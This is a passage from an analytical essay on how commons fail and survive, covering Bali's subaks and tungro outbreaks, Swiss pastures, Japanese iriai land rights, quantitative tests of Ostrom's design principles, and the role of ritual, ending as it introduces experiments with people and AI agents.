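The losses were probably very uneven. According to Tautera, in *Present Status of Rice and Legume Virus Diseases in Indonesia*, tungro infected 20,000 hectares in Bali between 1980 and 1985 and destroyed about 33,200 tonnes of rice. The tonnage is a rough guess, because it assumes the same loss on every infected hectare, while real losses ranged from one tonne per hectare to the entire crop. The infected area is more informative. Bali's subaks still farmed about 86,000 hectares in 2010, so 20,000 hectares over six years would be around 4% of the rice land in an average year. Planthoppers and the fungus did further damage, but the tungro figures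 suggest local disasters rather than an island-wide crop failure.

Meanwhile, Indonesia's rice production rose from 17.8 million tonnes in 1972 to 33.2 million in 1983, according to Tautera's figures. The programme may have been both a national success and a disaster in parts of Bali, and officials who looked mainly at the national total would have had little reason to change it.

Farmers pressed to return to coordinated planting, but consultants and officials who supported modernisation resisted. Official reports had mentioned the water temples only as a "rice cult". By the mid-1980s, officials were beginning to recognise the temples' practical use, and the government later supported their role in pest control.

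### Lost schedules or lost predators

Two critics of Lansing, Falvo and the anthropologist Andrew Vayda, point to insecticides and rice varieties. Insecticides also kill the spiders and wasps that prey on pests, and farmers had planted large areas with varieties vulnerable to some pests. Either change might have caused outbreaks even if the temples had kept their schedules.

Hauser-Schäublin reports that Vayda accused Lansing of confirmation bias for ruling out other explanations from the beginning. Vayda also held that the green leafhopper and the brown planthopper were "much less a threat" before the Green Revolution. If so, the temple schedules can't have developed as a defence against them. Lansing and de Vet replied with colonial reports of mice and rats in the fields, but Hauser-Schäublin points out that this evidence does not rebut a claim about two insects. Rats would still have given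 farmers a reason to leave their fields bare at the same time, and the joint fallow could have kept insects down without anyone intending it.

The strongest evidence for the insecticide explanation comes from outside Bali. *The role of biodiversity in the dynamics and management of insect pests* (Way and Heong, 1994) describes two adjoining rice fields, only one of which received an insecticide that killed predators. About 300 times as many brown planthoppers developed in the treated field. *Are planthopper problems caused by a breakdown in ecosystem services?* (Heong) also attributes outbreaks to the loss of natural controls, which can follow floods, droughts, or excessive use of fertiliser or pesticide.

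Way and Heong go further and argue that planting together can make pests worse. The pests' predators need food all year, and staggered crops give them a steady supply of insects. A joint fallow starves the predators as well as the pests, so the next generation of pests may multiply before the predators return.

The evidence includes light-trap catches from a 182-hectare research farm in the Philippines where planting dates always overlapped. Each trap caught roughly 12,000 brown planthoppers a year in 1970–82, but only about 850 a year in 1985–90. By the later period, the farm had cut back on insecticides but had not begun planting its fields together. More resistant rice might explain part of the fall in planthoppers, but not a similar fall in stem borers, moths whose larvae tunnel into the plant.

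A comparison from Java is more direct because it involved neighbouring areas with the same rice varieties. Planthoppers increased 5- to 10-fold over three generations where farmers had staggered their planting, and 52- to 88-fold where they had planted together. After 35 days, samples from the staggered area also contained 45 adult wasps of the kind that attack planthopper eggs, compared with 3 in samples from the other area.

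Lansing accepts that insecticides killed predators in Bali, but his surveys there in the 1990s found significantly fewer pests of all kinds in subaks with a joint fallow. He also argues that the size of the area matters. Research in Java found that planting at the same time controlled pests over 10 to 100 hectares with short fallows, but worked poorly over thousands of hectares with long fallows, where predators returned too late. Most subaks are much closer to the smaller scale. Patches of rice at different stages of growth could let predators survive in one block while the pests starve in the next, although nobody seems to have shown that this is why Bali's mosaic works.

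The case for planting together is stronger for tungro than for planthoppers. Leafhoppers can spread the virus only after picking it up from a diseased plant, so a period without rice removes the source of infection as well as the insects' food. Suzuki and colleagues call large-scale joint planting, followed by a fallow or another crop, the most successful way to control the disease. They took this conclusion from earlier work on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, because their own Balinese fields were in areas with staggered planting. But they found that a few badly infected fields among staggered crops could start an outbreak, which might then spread to farmers who had planted together.

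They also have some evidence that predators are not the main explanation for tungro. In 14 sets of counts at one Balinese site, they found no significant link between the number of predators per young leafhopper and the later loss of leafhoppers from the fields. They attributed the changes in leafhopper numbers to the insects flying to younger rice. Way and Heong reply that leafhoppers, too, increase greatly where insecticides kill their enemies, but admit that explanations of tungro outbreaks are speculative.

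Rice yields at Lanrang, a research station in South Sulawesi, depended heavily on the planting date. Tautera reproduces average yields over four years for rice planted in each month. Crops planted in May yielded about 6 tonnes per hectare and those planted in November more than 5, while crops planted in March and September yielded nothing. The good months came a few weeks after most of the surrounding rice had been harvested, when leafhoppers had run out of food. Lanrang had tungro all year, which made it ideal for testing varieties, but its results probably exaggerate how much planting dates matter elsewhere.

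Cabunagan et al. (2001), in *Synchrony of planting and proportions of susceptible varieties affect rice tungro disease*, found support for both explanations in Philippine surveys from 1995 to 1997. Epidemics depended on whether farmers planted together and on how much vulnerable rice they grew. Rosida (2020), in *Epidemiological study on the current status of rice tungro disease*, reports that well-timed planting and a rotation of varieties controlled tungro in South Sulawesi, and that the control programme was no longer strictly followed by the early 1990s. Tungro continued to decline after the programme ended, which is hard to reconcile with the view that joint planting is essential.

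The most plausible explanation for Bali's outbreaks therefore differs from pest to pest. Insecticides probably did much to cause the planthopper outbreaks. Tungro needed vulnerable rice and a continuous supply of diseased plants, so the loss of the joint fallow is a more convincing cause of its spread. PB 50's vulnerability can explain the fungus, which a shortage of spiders and wasps can't.

### What the Bali episode can prove

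Lansing and Miller call the episode a natural experiment, meaning a change in the world that researchers can study roughly as if they had arranged it. It has a serious flaw as an experiment because the temple schedules, rice varieties, number of crops, fertiliser and pesticides all changed within a few years. A good comparison would need some subaks that adopted the new rice and chemicals but kept their schedules, and others that gave up their schedules but kept the old rice, but the published accounts include neither kind.

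The recovery is similarly hard to attribute to a single cause. Farmers went back to the temple schedules in the mid-1980s, but in 1986 the Indonesian government also banned 57 insecticide products from rice fields because of planthopper outbreaks. The return of the planthoppers' predators could explain some of the improvement.

Rice-growing areas without Balinese water temples offer a rough check. Planthoppers became a serious problem in parts of Java in 1969–70, and tungro infected almost 98,000 hectares in South Sulawesi between 1972 and 1975, so the outbreaks did not require the loss of a temple system. But Tautera notes that the first two Javanese areas affected were both irrigated and grew rice year-round, so they too lacked a shared fallow. These cases weaken the claim that temples are necessary, but not the claim about continuous cropping.

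Even the old schedules are in some doubt. In 1980, Mark Poffenberger and Mary Zurbuchen, who had studied Balinese farming in the previous decade, wrote that farmers had traditionally controlled insects by staggering their planting, which stopped the insects from reproducing continuously. They may have been describing the same arrangement as Lansing, although their account appears to contradict his. If each block plants together and neighbouring blocks plant at different times, an observer could fairly call the valley's schedule staggered.

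The episode does show that experts working for a central authority could disrupt a local arrangement whose purpose they did not understand, and that they were slow to notice the damage. They treated each outbreak as a technical problem for plant breeders or chemical companies, although farmers in different subaks needed to agree on when to leave their fields empty. Even if Vayda's explanation is right, the officials made a harmful mistake by promoting more insecticide.

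However, the case doesn't show that a central authority can't coordinate farmers. In South Sulawesi, researchers worked out planting dates from insect counts and rainfall, and the resulting programme controlled tungro without water temples. Bali's officials might have done the same if they had known that timing mattered. The case also doesn't show how much ritual contributed, because the ceremonies and the practical timetable returned together.

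### Twenty subaks and a coastal highway

Officials could repeal the cropping rules of the 1970s, but farmers who have sold their land can't easily bring it back into a subak. *Averting Evolutionary Suicide from the Tragedy of the Commons* (Lansing, Chung et al., 2021) estimates that about 800 subaks survive in Bali. Of the roughly 86,000 hectares that subaks managed in 2010, between 1,000 and 2,000 have gone out of production each year. At that rate, subaks lose 12% to 23% of the land in a decade. The estimate does not separate land converted to tourism, housing or roads from land that farmers abandoned because others had taken their water.

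Lansing and colleagues also surveyed about 25 farmers in each of 20 subaks. They wanted to know why some groups keep their "steering capacity", which roughly means the ability to make joint decisions and carry them out. Their hypothesis was that a threat to something valuable makes members cooperate more, because they have more to lose if the group fails. They wrote it as

SC = f(T, −D, −B)

SC is steering capacity, and T is the threat that farmers see to their shared resource, such as water shortages. D is dominance, meaning that some members put themselves above the group, and B is breakdowns in following the rules. Under the formula, steering capacity should rise with T and fall with D and B, by unspecified amounts.

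The researchers grouped the subaks using answers to the 19 most informative of the survey's 35 questions. Sixteen fell into a cooperative cluster, in which farmers generally planted together, attended meetings and joined in maintenance and rituals. The other four formed two pairs.

One pair of subaks, Betuas and Selukat, lies near the sea. Eleven natural springs give them plenty of water, and their farmers were the most satisfied with their supply. In 2002, people learned that a coastal highway would cross the area, and speculators began buying the rice fields. Many farmers became sharecroppers on their former land, paying the owner part of the harvest. The finished highway cuts through both subaks, and both heads said their subak might collapse. Both subaks scored high for dominance, but Betuas had by far the highest score for breakdowns, at 71, and Selukat scored 0.

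The other pair had trouble with irrigation. Kulub Atas had frequent water shortages, a main canal in need of repair and an unpopular head. Its threat score of 90 was the highest in the survey. Yet its farmers rated the condition of their subak at 3.64, not far below the average of 3.82 and well above the 2.85 in Betuas. Mantring had the lowest harvest of the 20 subaks, frequent water theft and poorly coordinated planting, but its farmers gave it 3.70. Lansing and colleagues take these ratings as a sign that farmers facing a serious threat were still trying to keep their subaks working.

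The general relationship between threats and cooperation depends heavily on Betuas and Selukat, the two highway subaks. In the ten subaks with the lowest threat scores, dominance averages 4.2 and breakdowns 9.5, compared with 1.3 and 2.2 in the ten with the highest scores. Without Betuas and Selukat, the low-threat averages drop to 1.5 and 3.0, so most of the difference disappears. Those two had plenty of water because of their geography and lost control of their land because of a road, so their troubles don't show that a lack of danger made farmers uncooperative.

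A survey taken at one time also can't establish whether the threat or the level of cooperation came first. A threat might make farmers cooperate, but a group that cooperates badly will also let its canals decay and run short of water. Mantring could be an example of either. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would need to follow the same subaks through several years of changing threats.

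Members of Pakudui, one of the 16 cooperative subaks, kept managing their irrigation together despite a bitter quarrel between a group of 60 households and a group of 15. The quarrel began in the 1960s over income from rice that belonged to a village temple, which might otherwise have united them. One group thought this income should count as its contribution to the temple's rituals. In the year before the survey, one group stopped the other from burying a member in the cemetery for two days, until the police intervened.

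The highway exposed a weakness in the subaks' rules. Farmers can vote on planting dates and fine someone who takes too much water, but they have much less control over who buys the fields. A new owner who expects to build on the land gains little from a good harvest or a working canal. Fewer farmers are then left to maintain the system, and each has more reason to sell.

### Swiss pastures with too few animals

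Swiss grazing commons have lost members more slowly. Work in factories, offices and tourism pays better than keeping cattle, and imported food and changes in farming have reduced the value of summer grass. Families have sold their animals or kept them in the valley. Törbel's winter rule does not prevent this, because it sets a maximum herd size but no minimum.

Members still have to maintain the paths, water troughs and fences when the herd shrinks. Suppose an alp needs 800 hours of upkeep a year and its members owe eight hours for each cow. With 100 cows, they owe exactly enough. With only 60, they owe 480 hours, and 320 hours of work are left undone. The group can raise the requirement to about 13 hours per cow, but then some of the remaining owners may decide the alp is no longer worth the trouble.

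Neglect also makes a pasture more work to maintain. Cattle keep scrub down by eating young shoots and trampling the ground. Where they stop grazing, green alder and other shrubs spread into the grass. Once the bushes are tall and dense, cattle avoid them and people have to cut them back by hand, so a pasture that lost its cows over twenty years may not recover just because the cows return.

Federal payments for summer grazing reduce this pressure by making it worthwhile to send up animals that would otherwise stay in the valley. They also make the alp depend on federal government decisions. The herders may still run their own meetings and divide the work, but part of their income now comes from taxpayers, who pay for open landscapes and rare plants as well as for cheese.

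Some groups, including those in Grindelwald, have adapted their rules. One change is to accept cattle from outsiders. Törbel's residents kept newcomers out when land was scarce, but a group with spare grass may need outsiders' cows. Groups can also replace compulsory labour with a fee and hire workers, which is easier for those with other income, such as from leasing land for building.

A group may fail to make such changes even when they would help. Where membership passes down through families, some voting members may no longer keep cattle. They have little to gain from spending more on the pasture, and the active farmers may lack the votes to require it. Haller and colleagues' criticism that Ostrom neglected power matters here, because a group can't adapt unless the members who need a new rule can get it adopted.

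### How Japanese villagers lost the commons and then the need for it

The decline of iriai began in 1873, when the Meiji government, which had replaced the shogunate five years earlier, introduced a land tax payable in money. To collect it, officials needed an owner for every piece of land. Iriai did not fit this system well, because a village might have used a hillside for centuries without a document proving it owned the land.

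Over the following years, officials divided land into state and private property, and much of the iriai land went to the state. Villagers who continued to gather fuel or fodder there could be treated as trespassers. Elsewhere, villagers registered the commons in the names of a few leading residents or of a local shrine. This kept the land out of state ownership, but its legal owners did not match its users, which caused trouble when the named owners died or wanted to sell.

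The Civil Code that took effect in 1898 recognised iriai rights and left their content to local custom, but villagers could not count on using them on land the state had taken. In 1915, Japan's highest court held that iriai rights on such land no longer existed. The Supreme Court took a more favourable view in 1973, but by then most villagers no longer relied on the land as their grandparents had. When they most needed the forest, many villages therefore lacked the freedom to organise that Ostrom's seventh principle calls for.

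Iriai nevertheless survived in many places, including the villages north of Mount Fuji that McKean studied. After the Second World War, the villagers' need for it declined as chemical fertiliser replaced leaves and grass, machines replaced the horses that had eaten the winter fodder, and kerosene and gas replaced firewood and charcoal. Hardly anyone wanted to cut the grass any more, so there was little use in ringing a temple bell to open the cutting season. The rules had protected plants from households that would have cut them too early, but now the grassland needed people to burn and mow it, or it would turn into scrub and forest.

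Many villages planted cedar and cypress for timber instead. A young plantation needs weeding for several years, then pruning and thinning. Under collective management, everyone who shares the eventual profit is tempted to leave this work to others. A household that looks after its own plot and keeps the proceeds has a stronger reason to tend its trees. Netting's explanation of private meadows in Törbel also applies here, because careful work by one family can raise the yield. However, collective management makes it easier to build forest roads and guard against fire, and if timber prices fall so far that the trees are no longer worth the labour, a household may neglect its own plot too.

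In 1966, Japan passed a law to modernise iriai forest rights and encourage productive forestry by making ownership clear. Villagers could convert their customary rights into ordinary property, either by dividing the land among themselves or by forming a cooperative to own it. All rights-holders had to agree, which protected minorities but allowed a single objector to stop the conversion.

Ordinary ownership can also make a forest harder to manage as a village shrinks. Under many iriai customs, people who moved away lost their rights, so the forest's users were still the people who lived beside it. An ordinary owner can keep a share after moving to Tokyo and leave it to several children. After two generations, the remaining villagers may need permission from dozens of people they have never met to sell timber or repair a road. Legal recognition is therefore not always enough to preserve a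 commons, because the form of ownership can change who has a say in it.

### Five conditions for failure

Some of these failures were easier to reverse than others. In the mid-1980s, Balinese farmers still wanted a common schedule, knew how to arrange one and had the temples to meet in, so they could resume it within a few seasons once the government stopped opposing it. Restoring iriai rights to a Japanese village today would not make its residents need thatch and fodder, and a Swiss alp can lose its herders even when the legal rights to it are secure.

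| Condition | Clearest case | How the commons weakened | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed rules | Bali in the 1970s | Farmers had to crop almost continuously and gave up the joint fallow | New rice and insecticides arrived at the same time |
| Lost dependence on the resource | Japan after the Second World War | Fuel, fertiliser and machines from outside replaced wood and grass | Timber plantations gave some villages a new reason to manage the forest |
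| Exit of members | Swiss alpine pastures | Fewer owners had to maintain the same land | Subsidies hide how many more would leave without them |
| Change faster than rules adapt | Betuas and Selukat in Bali | Speculators bought fields that the subaks had no effective way to keep in farming | Only two of the 20 subaks in the survey faced this |
| Loss of legal standing | Japan from 1873 | The state became the owner of land that villages had long used | Custom kept some commons going without secure title |

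## Comparisons across many communities, and the part played by ritual

Bali's subaks, Törbel and the villages below Mount Fuji became famous because they lasted. Suppose that 100 villages appoint forest guards and 100 do not, and that half of each group ruin their forests within a century. A scholar who visits only the 50 villages that had guards and kept their forests may credit the guards, although villages without guards did just as well. To judge a rule, researchers also need to know how often failed commons had it and how commons without it fared.

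Ostrom studied failures as well as successes. Janssen and Anderies (2013) recall in *A Multi-Method Approach to Study Robustness of Social-Ecological Systems* that from 1985 she and her colleagues coded about 100 case studies of fisheries and irrigation systems. She proposed her eight design principles as hypotheses that fitted many such cases. The same cases could not also test the principles, so other researchers tested them on studies published after her 1990 book.

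### How the design principles fared in 77 cases

The largest early test is by Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They coded 91 studies, which described 77 cases in enough detail to examine individually. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven features. For each case, they recorded which features were present and whether the community had managed its resource well over the long term or had clearly failed. They left a blank wherever the original author was silent or ambiguous.

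| Feature | Successes among cases with it | Successes among cases without it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Clear membership | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Cheap local ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
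| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Clear boundaries of the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Government accepts the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

For all eleven features, success was more common with the feature than without it. For ten of them, a gap this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the feature had nothing to do with success. For nesting, the figure was 6.5%. Nesting and government recognition, the two features that concern relations with larger bodies, have some of the weakest support, although they matter most for any arrangement bigger than a village.

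Two forests in Nepal show why it may matter whom the monitors answer to. At Jylachitti, local households hired, paid and supervised two guards. At Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, and people were starting to take too much timber by the end of the study. But the municipality had also banned all harvesting, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected. Because the guards were enforcing this unpopular ban, the comparison can't separate its effect from the effect of who paid them.

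Missing data is a bigger weakness. Only 22 of the 77 cases had enough information to show whether benefits matched contributions, the feature with the second-best record. Knowing the outcome may also have influenced how researchers described each case, since vague boundaries are easier to notice in a fishery that has already collapsed. Loyalty to Ostrom's theory is a less likely source of bias, because studies that explicitly discussed her principles averaged 3.60 on a five-point scale of support for them, while studies that never mentioned them averaged 3.97.

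Recording only whether a rule exists can also hide differences in how it is enforced. Cox and colleagues discuss three Indian villages whose formal rules all included graduated sanctions, but only the village with the well-managed forest strictly applied them.

All the cases come from communities managing resources such as forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation water. Cox and colleagues did not analyse large systems, though they thought it plausible that several principles would apply at a larger scale. They expected pollution to need different arrangements from the use of natural resources. The table therefore offers little direct evidence about shared dangers, and none about agreements between states.

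### Which combinations go with success

A principle may help only in combination with others. For example, a clear boundary does little good if nobody watches it. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases to look for combinations of principles. They also used a stricter definition of success, which required a healthy resource and no serious problems of conflict or trust. By this standard, 39 cases succeeded and 30 failed. Neither definition accounts for what happened to people whom the group had shut out.

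The successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the eleven features, compared with 4.3 in the failures. Baggio and colleagues write that cases with ten or eleven features always succeeded, but their figures for cases with "more than 9" show success rates of 86% in irrigation and 83% in forestry. Either one of these statements must be wrong, or the "more than 9" group must include cases with exactly nine. In either case, communities with most of the features usually succeeded.

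Baggio and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis, which records each case as a list of yes-or-no answers and searches for the shortest combinations of answers that go with success. No single feature was enough to produce success alone. However, only 27 cases had complete information, and eleven yes-or-no features can combine in 2,048 ways, so a "successful combination" may be based on only a couple of villages. They repeated the analysis twice, treating every blank first as an absence and then as a presence, and the results changed enough that they warn against recommending any one combination.

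Rules that fit local conditions and benefits that match contributions were linked to success across all three types of resource. They appeared together in many of the successes and very few of the failures. The result for graduated sanctions is less certain. Baggio and colleagues rank them with these two features, but the 2010 review, which drew on the same cases, placed them in the lower half. Nearly a third of the recoded cases had no information about sanctions, so small differences in coding could easily change their rank.

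The useful combination also seemed to depend on how far the resource moves and how easily people can watch it. Clear membership mattered more in fisheries, where both boats and fish move across open water. Monitoring mattered more in forests and irrigation systems. For example, a farmer at the end of a canal who has no water can find out why by looking upstream.

*Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a 2025 review, also supports Ostrom's principles and suggests some reasons they work. Drawing a boundary, for instance, gives members a group to identify with. It also requires them to know one another, which is easier in a village than in an industry whose members may keep their work secret.

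### Why adopting the principles may not work

Even a perfect correlation would not show that a struggling group could save its commons by adopting the missing principles. Groups whose members already trust one another may find it easier both to write good rules and to look after their land. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued in 1992 that Ostrom's successful cases shared something more basic, a community of "mutually vulnerable actors". Bali's upstream farmers, who shared water because pests could spread to them from the fields downstream, are a good example.

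Causation can also run in the opposite direction. A study of 95 community forests in the Indian Himalaya, which Cox and colleagues describe, found that forests with guards were in worse condition. The researchers concluded that villagers hired guards because their forests were already in trouble. If they were right, it would have been a mistake to dismiss the guards because of this correlation.

Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides which communities receive help. In *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, Slough, Rubenson and colleagues combined trials from six countries. They introduced monitoring in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. According to Purohit's brief of the same title, outside NGOs or governments helped set up the schemes, and local monitors were trained and paid to report regularly on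 forests or water. Over about a year, monitoring modestly reduced pollution and resource use. It had the greatest effect where the problems were worst.

In five countries, but not in Brazil, at least 80% of the communities kept up the monitoring in every quarter. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that communities were less likely to start if their leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate. Ostrom had noticed that communities had the same difficulty when writing rules.

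A more ambitious trial in northern Namibia had disappointing results, although it did improve management. Coppock, Crowley and colleagues (2022), in *Community-based rangeland management in Namibia improves resource governance*, studied a four-year programme that encouraged cattle owners to combine their herds and move them between pastures on an agreed plan. They randomly assigned 19 of 38 areas to receive the programme. When it ended, about 50% of herd managers in those areas planned their grazing with others, compared with 22% in the other areas. About 72% combined their cattle with their neighbours', compared with 38%. Most of the improvements in management remained two years later.

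The grass had not recovered, however. Plants covered about 17% of the ground in the dry season, against 22% in areas without the programme, and households were no better off. Coppock and colleagues suspect that the programme had made its pastures attractive to outsiders by building water points and asking members to leave some grass as a reserve. Managers there were more likely to report uninvited herds (23% against 16%). The soil and the annual grasses may also have been slow to respond. The members had learned to cooperate but could not keep other people's cattle out, which is broadly consistent with the studies of combinations.

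Janssen and Anderies cite studies in which farmer-run irrigation systems were better maintained, delivered more water to the far end and grew more crops than systems run by government agencies, although the agencies usually had more modern equipment. The agencies had often built canals without finding out who already held rights to the water. This is a good reason to consult users first, but it is weaker evidence against central authority in general. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* finds both good and bad results in the cases studied.

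### Setting a date and making it public

None of Ostrom's eight principles mentions ritual, but scholars have proposed that it might help a commons in practical ways by fixing the timing of work, creating common knowledge, letting people show commitment through sacrifice, and adding the fear of supernatural punishment.

*Pigs for the Ancestors* (1968), by the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, is the classic account of how ritual can regulate land use. It describes the Tsembaga, about 200 people in the mountains of New Guinea who grew root crops and kept pigs. After a war, they planted a sacred shrub called *rumbim* and could not fight again until they had uprooted it. They also owed their ancestors pigs for help in the fighting, so they let the herd grow for years. Eventually the pigs ate so much garden produce and broke into so many gardens that people would no longer put up with them. The Tsembaga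 then uprooted the shrub and held a festival lasting about a year, during which they killed much of the herd and gave pork to their allies. After that they could go to war again.

Rappaport argued that this cycle kept the number of pigs within what the gardens could support and put long truces between wars. The festival's timing depended on how much trouble the pigs were causing, not on a calendar, so the cycle worked somewhat like a thermostat, and nobody had to measure the soil. But Rappaport saw only one festival in a cycle that took a decade or more, and he reconstructed much of the rest from what people told him. He also didn't have a similar group without the ritual to compare. His account shows how a rite could regulate land use, but it is weak evidence that the Tsembaga would have damaged their land without the ritual.

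When each person will act only if others do, everyone needs to know the date and also that the others know it. Suppose each of 50 households will keep its goats out of a wood until 1 June only if it expects the other 49 to do the same. If the headman sends every household a private note, each knows the date but can't be sure the others got one. If he announces it at a festival, everyone can see everyone else listening.

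The game theorist Michael Chwe developed this idea in *Rational Ritual* (2001). He noted that people at many ceremonies sit in a circle facing inwards, which lets each person see that the others are paying attention. He also found that companies selling goods that people want because others have them, such as computers in the 1980s, paid more per viewer to advertise on the most popular television programmes. A viewer of the Super Bowl knows that millions of others are watching too. The advertising data support his account of common knowledge, but they come from a setting very different from a commons. Common knowledge also helps only people who want to act together, which the herders in Ostrom's game do not.

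### Showing commitment at a cost

People who plan to cheat can still promise to cooperate, but a demanding ritual may help a group tell them from committed members. Suppose that membership is worth 100 to someone who means to stay and work, and 40 to someone who means to live off the others for a while. If joining requires giving up 60, only the committed person gains by joining. The sacrifice need not produce anything useful, since it helps the group by discouraging the freeloader.

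The anthropologist Richard Sosis tested this idea on American communes, whose members shared work and property and so were constantly tempted to do less than their share. He and Eric Bressler (2003) collected data on 83 communes from the 19th century and counted the sacrifices each required, such as giving up alcohol, meat or contact with outsiders. Religious communes generally outlasted secular ones. Religious communes that required more sacrifices also tended to last longer, but extra sacrifices made no clear difference among secular communes.

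The simplest version of the theory does not easily explain the secular result, because giving up meat is as much of a sacrifice for an atheist as for a believer. Sosis argues that people who regard a demand as sacred stop asking whether it is worthwhile, while members of a secular commune keep asking and eventually leave. The two kinds of commune may also have attracted different people. The study measures how long groups lasted, not how well they treated their land, and a commune could last a century and still exhaust its soil.

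### Fear of supernatural punishment

Guards and fines require people to watch for rule-breaking and punish it, work that each villager would rather leave to others. *Supernatural monitoring and sanctioning in community-based resource management* (Hartberg, Cox and Villamayor-Tomas, 2016) discusses the proposal that religion solves this problem by passing the work to gods or spirits. If villagers believe that a spirit sees every tree they cut down and makes rule-breakers ill, they may obey the rules even when alone in the forest.

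Hartberg and colleagues found that the supposed punishments are mostly common misfortunes, which may help the belief persist. If a household has a one in five chance of a serious illness or a dead animal in any year, it has about a two in three chance of at least one within five years. At that rate, most people who cut a sacred tree will suffer something within five years that their neighbours can interpret as punishment. Neighbours can more easily overlook people who suffer without having broken a rule, or may suspect them of a secret offence.

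*The role of religion in community-based natural resource management* (Cox, Villamayor-Tomas and Hartberg, 2014) is the broadest survey of religious rules in commons. It covers 48 cases, 40 of them in Africa or Asia, and the most common subject is the sacred grove, a wood that people protect for religious reasons. A rule counted as religious if people explicitly appealed to a supernatural authority. By this standard, religion helped govern how much people could take in 88% of the cases, punishment in 81% and the boundaries of the resource in 75%. It helped decide who could use the resource in only 41%, and helped monitor users in 31%.

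The low figure for monitoring is surprising, since a spirit that punishes theft presumably has to notice it first. The original authors may have thought this too obvious to mention. Or villagers may have done most of the watching themselves, in which case religion would have saved them less work than the theory suggests.

These percentages can't show how common religious rules are or whether they work, because the researchers selected only cases in which religion played a part. According to the published abstract, religious governance can improve the condition of a resource. Showing that it usually does would require comparing similar commons with and without such beliefs. *Towards a psychology of religion and the environment* (Preston and Baimel, 2020) calls the wider evidence linking religion to care for nature inconsistent.

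Laboratory evidence is also uncertain. Cox and colleagues cite experiments in which people, even atheists, were more generous or cooperative after reading religious words. But when Gomes and McCullough (2015) repeated one such experiment with many more people, they found no effect.

Belief may also protect wildlife without any threat of punishment. *Common property and cosmology*, Ward's dissertation on the Miskitu of Nicaragua, reports that people with more beliefs in the personhood of animals and other parts of nature killed less wildlife by weight, and that this association was stronger among men. Ward's measure of these beliefs did not refer to punishment. The result is only a correlation, but it suggests that some hunters hold back out of respect for the animals.

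### Did useful rites help some subaks outlast others?

Balinese households spend a good deal of time and money on the yearly round of offerings. A family that skipped them would save both and still enjoy the lower pest losses that coordinated planting brings. Cultural multilevel selection may explain how such practices could still spread. According to this theory, people copy practices that seem to succeed, and groups can also prosper or fail because of the practices their members share.

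In a hypothetical example, two groups of ten farmers each share a water supply, and every farmer starts with a harvest of 10 units. A farmer who shares water gives up 1 unit but adds half a unit to the harvest of every member of the group, including their own. In a group with eight sharers, each sharer harvests 13 and each non-sharer 14. In a group with two sharers, each sharer harvests 10 and each non-sharer 11. Non-sharers do better within both groups. But most sharers belong to the more productive group, so across all 20 farmers, sharers average 12.4 and non-sharers 11.6.

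If each group had five sharers instead, the sharers would harvest 11.5 and the others 12.5. Sharing can spread only when differences between groups are large enough compared with differences within them, and when successful groups grow or other groups copy them. Rules and rituals might keep a group's members alike, since a farmer who attends the same ceremonies and faces the same fines as everyone else has less room to behave differently.

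In Bali, a subak that planted together might have harvested more rice than its neighbours, leading them to copy both its schedule and ceremonies. This would fill a gap in the computer models, which start with existing subaks and leave out how their rites arose. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* similarly links evolution to Ostrom's principles. For example, settling disputes quickly can keep one person's mistake from setting off a spiral in which more and more people stop cooperating.

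Almost any rite that has survived can look useful under this theory. Neighbours of a prosperous subak might have copied its ceremonies along with its tunnels, even if only the tunnels raised the harvest. The case for Bali rests largely on imagined scenarios, because the early written and archaeological records have too many gaps. A proper test would need records of many subaks with different rites, including their harvests and which of them failed. Even then, some would have failed for reasons unrelated to their rites, as Betuas and Selukat may because of a coastal highway.

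### What a secular procedure could do instead

Communities can fix dates without religious belief. Printed calendars have already replaced some of the Balinese priests' star-watching, and the fishers of Alanya start their rota with an ordinary lottery each September. A secular rule could also work like the Tsembaga's ritual, by requiring action when some measure reaches an agreed level, if people can agree on the measure.

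Common knowledge requires only a public event that everyone follows, so AI developers could create it through recurring procedures without any ceremony. Getting people to attend may be harder. Balinese farmers go to temple festivals for religious, family and social reasons as well as to hear about irrigation, whereas a secular meeting has to be worth attending for its business alone.

To secure commitment, a group can ask its members for a deposit and keep it if they break the rules. Unlike a religious sacrifice, a deposit costs an honest member very little, but somebody has to decide whether a member has broken a rule and have the power to keep the money. Sosis's results suggest that a secular group would gain little just by making membership more unpleasant.

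Fear of spirits is the hardest of the four to replace. Paid monitors can partly replace it, as the six-country trials found, but they cost money and can't see everything. A group also can't adopt a belief because it would be useful, the way it can vote to hire a guard. But Hartberg and colleagues point out that the spirits in these cases are usually local, which may limit how many people cooperate out of fear of them. A herder from elsewhere who has never heard of the spirit has no reason to keep out of its forest.

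## Experiments with people and with AI agents

Villages that kept their forests and pastures usually had meetings, rules, guards and fines together, so their records rarely show which of these mattered most. In a laboratory, researchers can let one group talk, let another fine its members and let a third do both. They can also replace the people with AI systems. Because the stakes in these experiments are small, the results are better evidence of how a rule changes behaviour than of whether a company or government would accept it.

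### Talking, fining or both

Thomas Hobbes thought that promises were only words unless somebody could enforce them. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this idea with groups of eight. Players divided tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared resource that paid less per token as the group put more in. The group would gain most by putting 36 tokens into the resource, but players who considered only their own earnings would together put in 64 and make about 39% of the possible gain. Some groups could talk, some could pay a fee to fine another player, and some could talk once and then fine.

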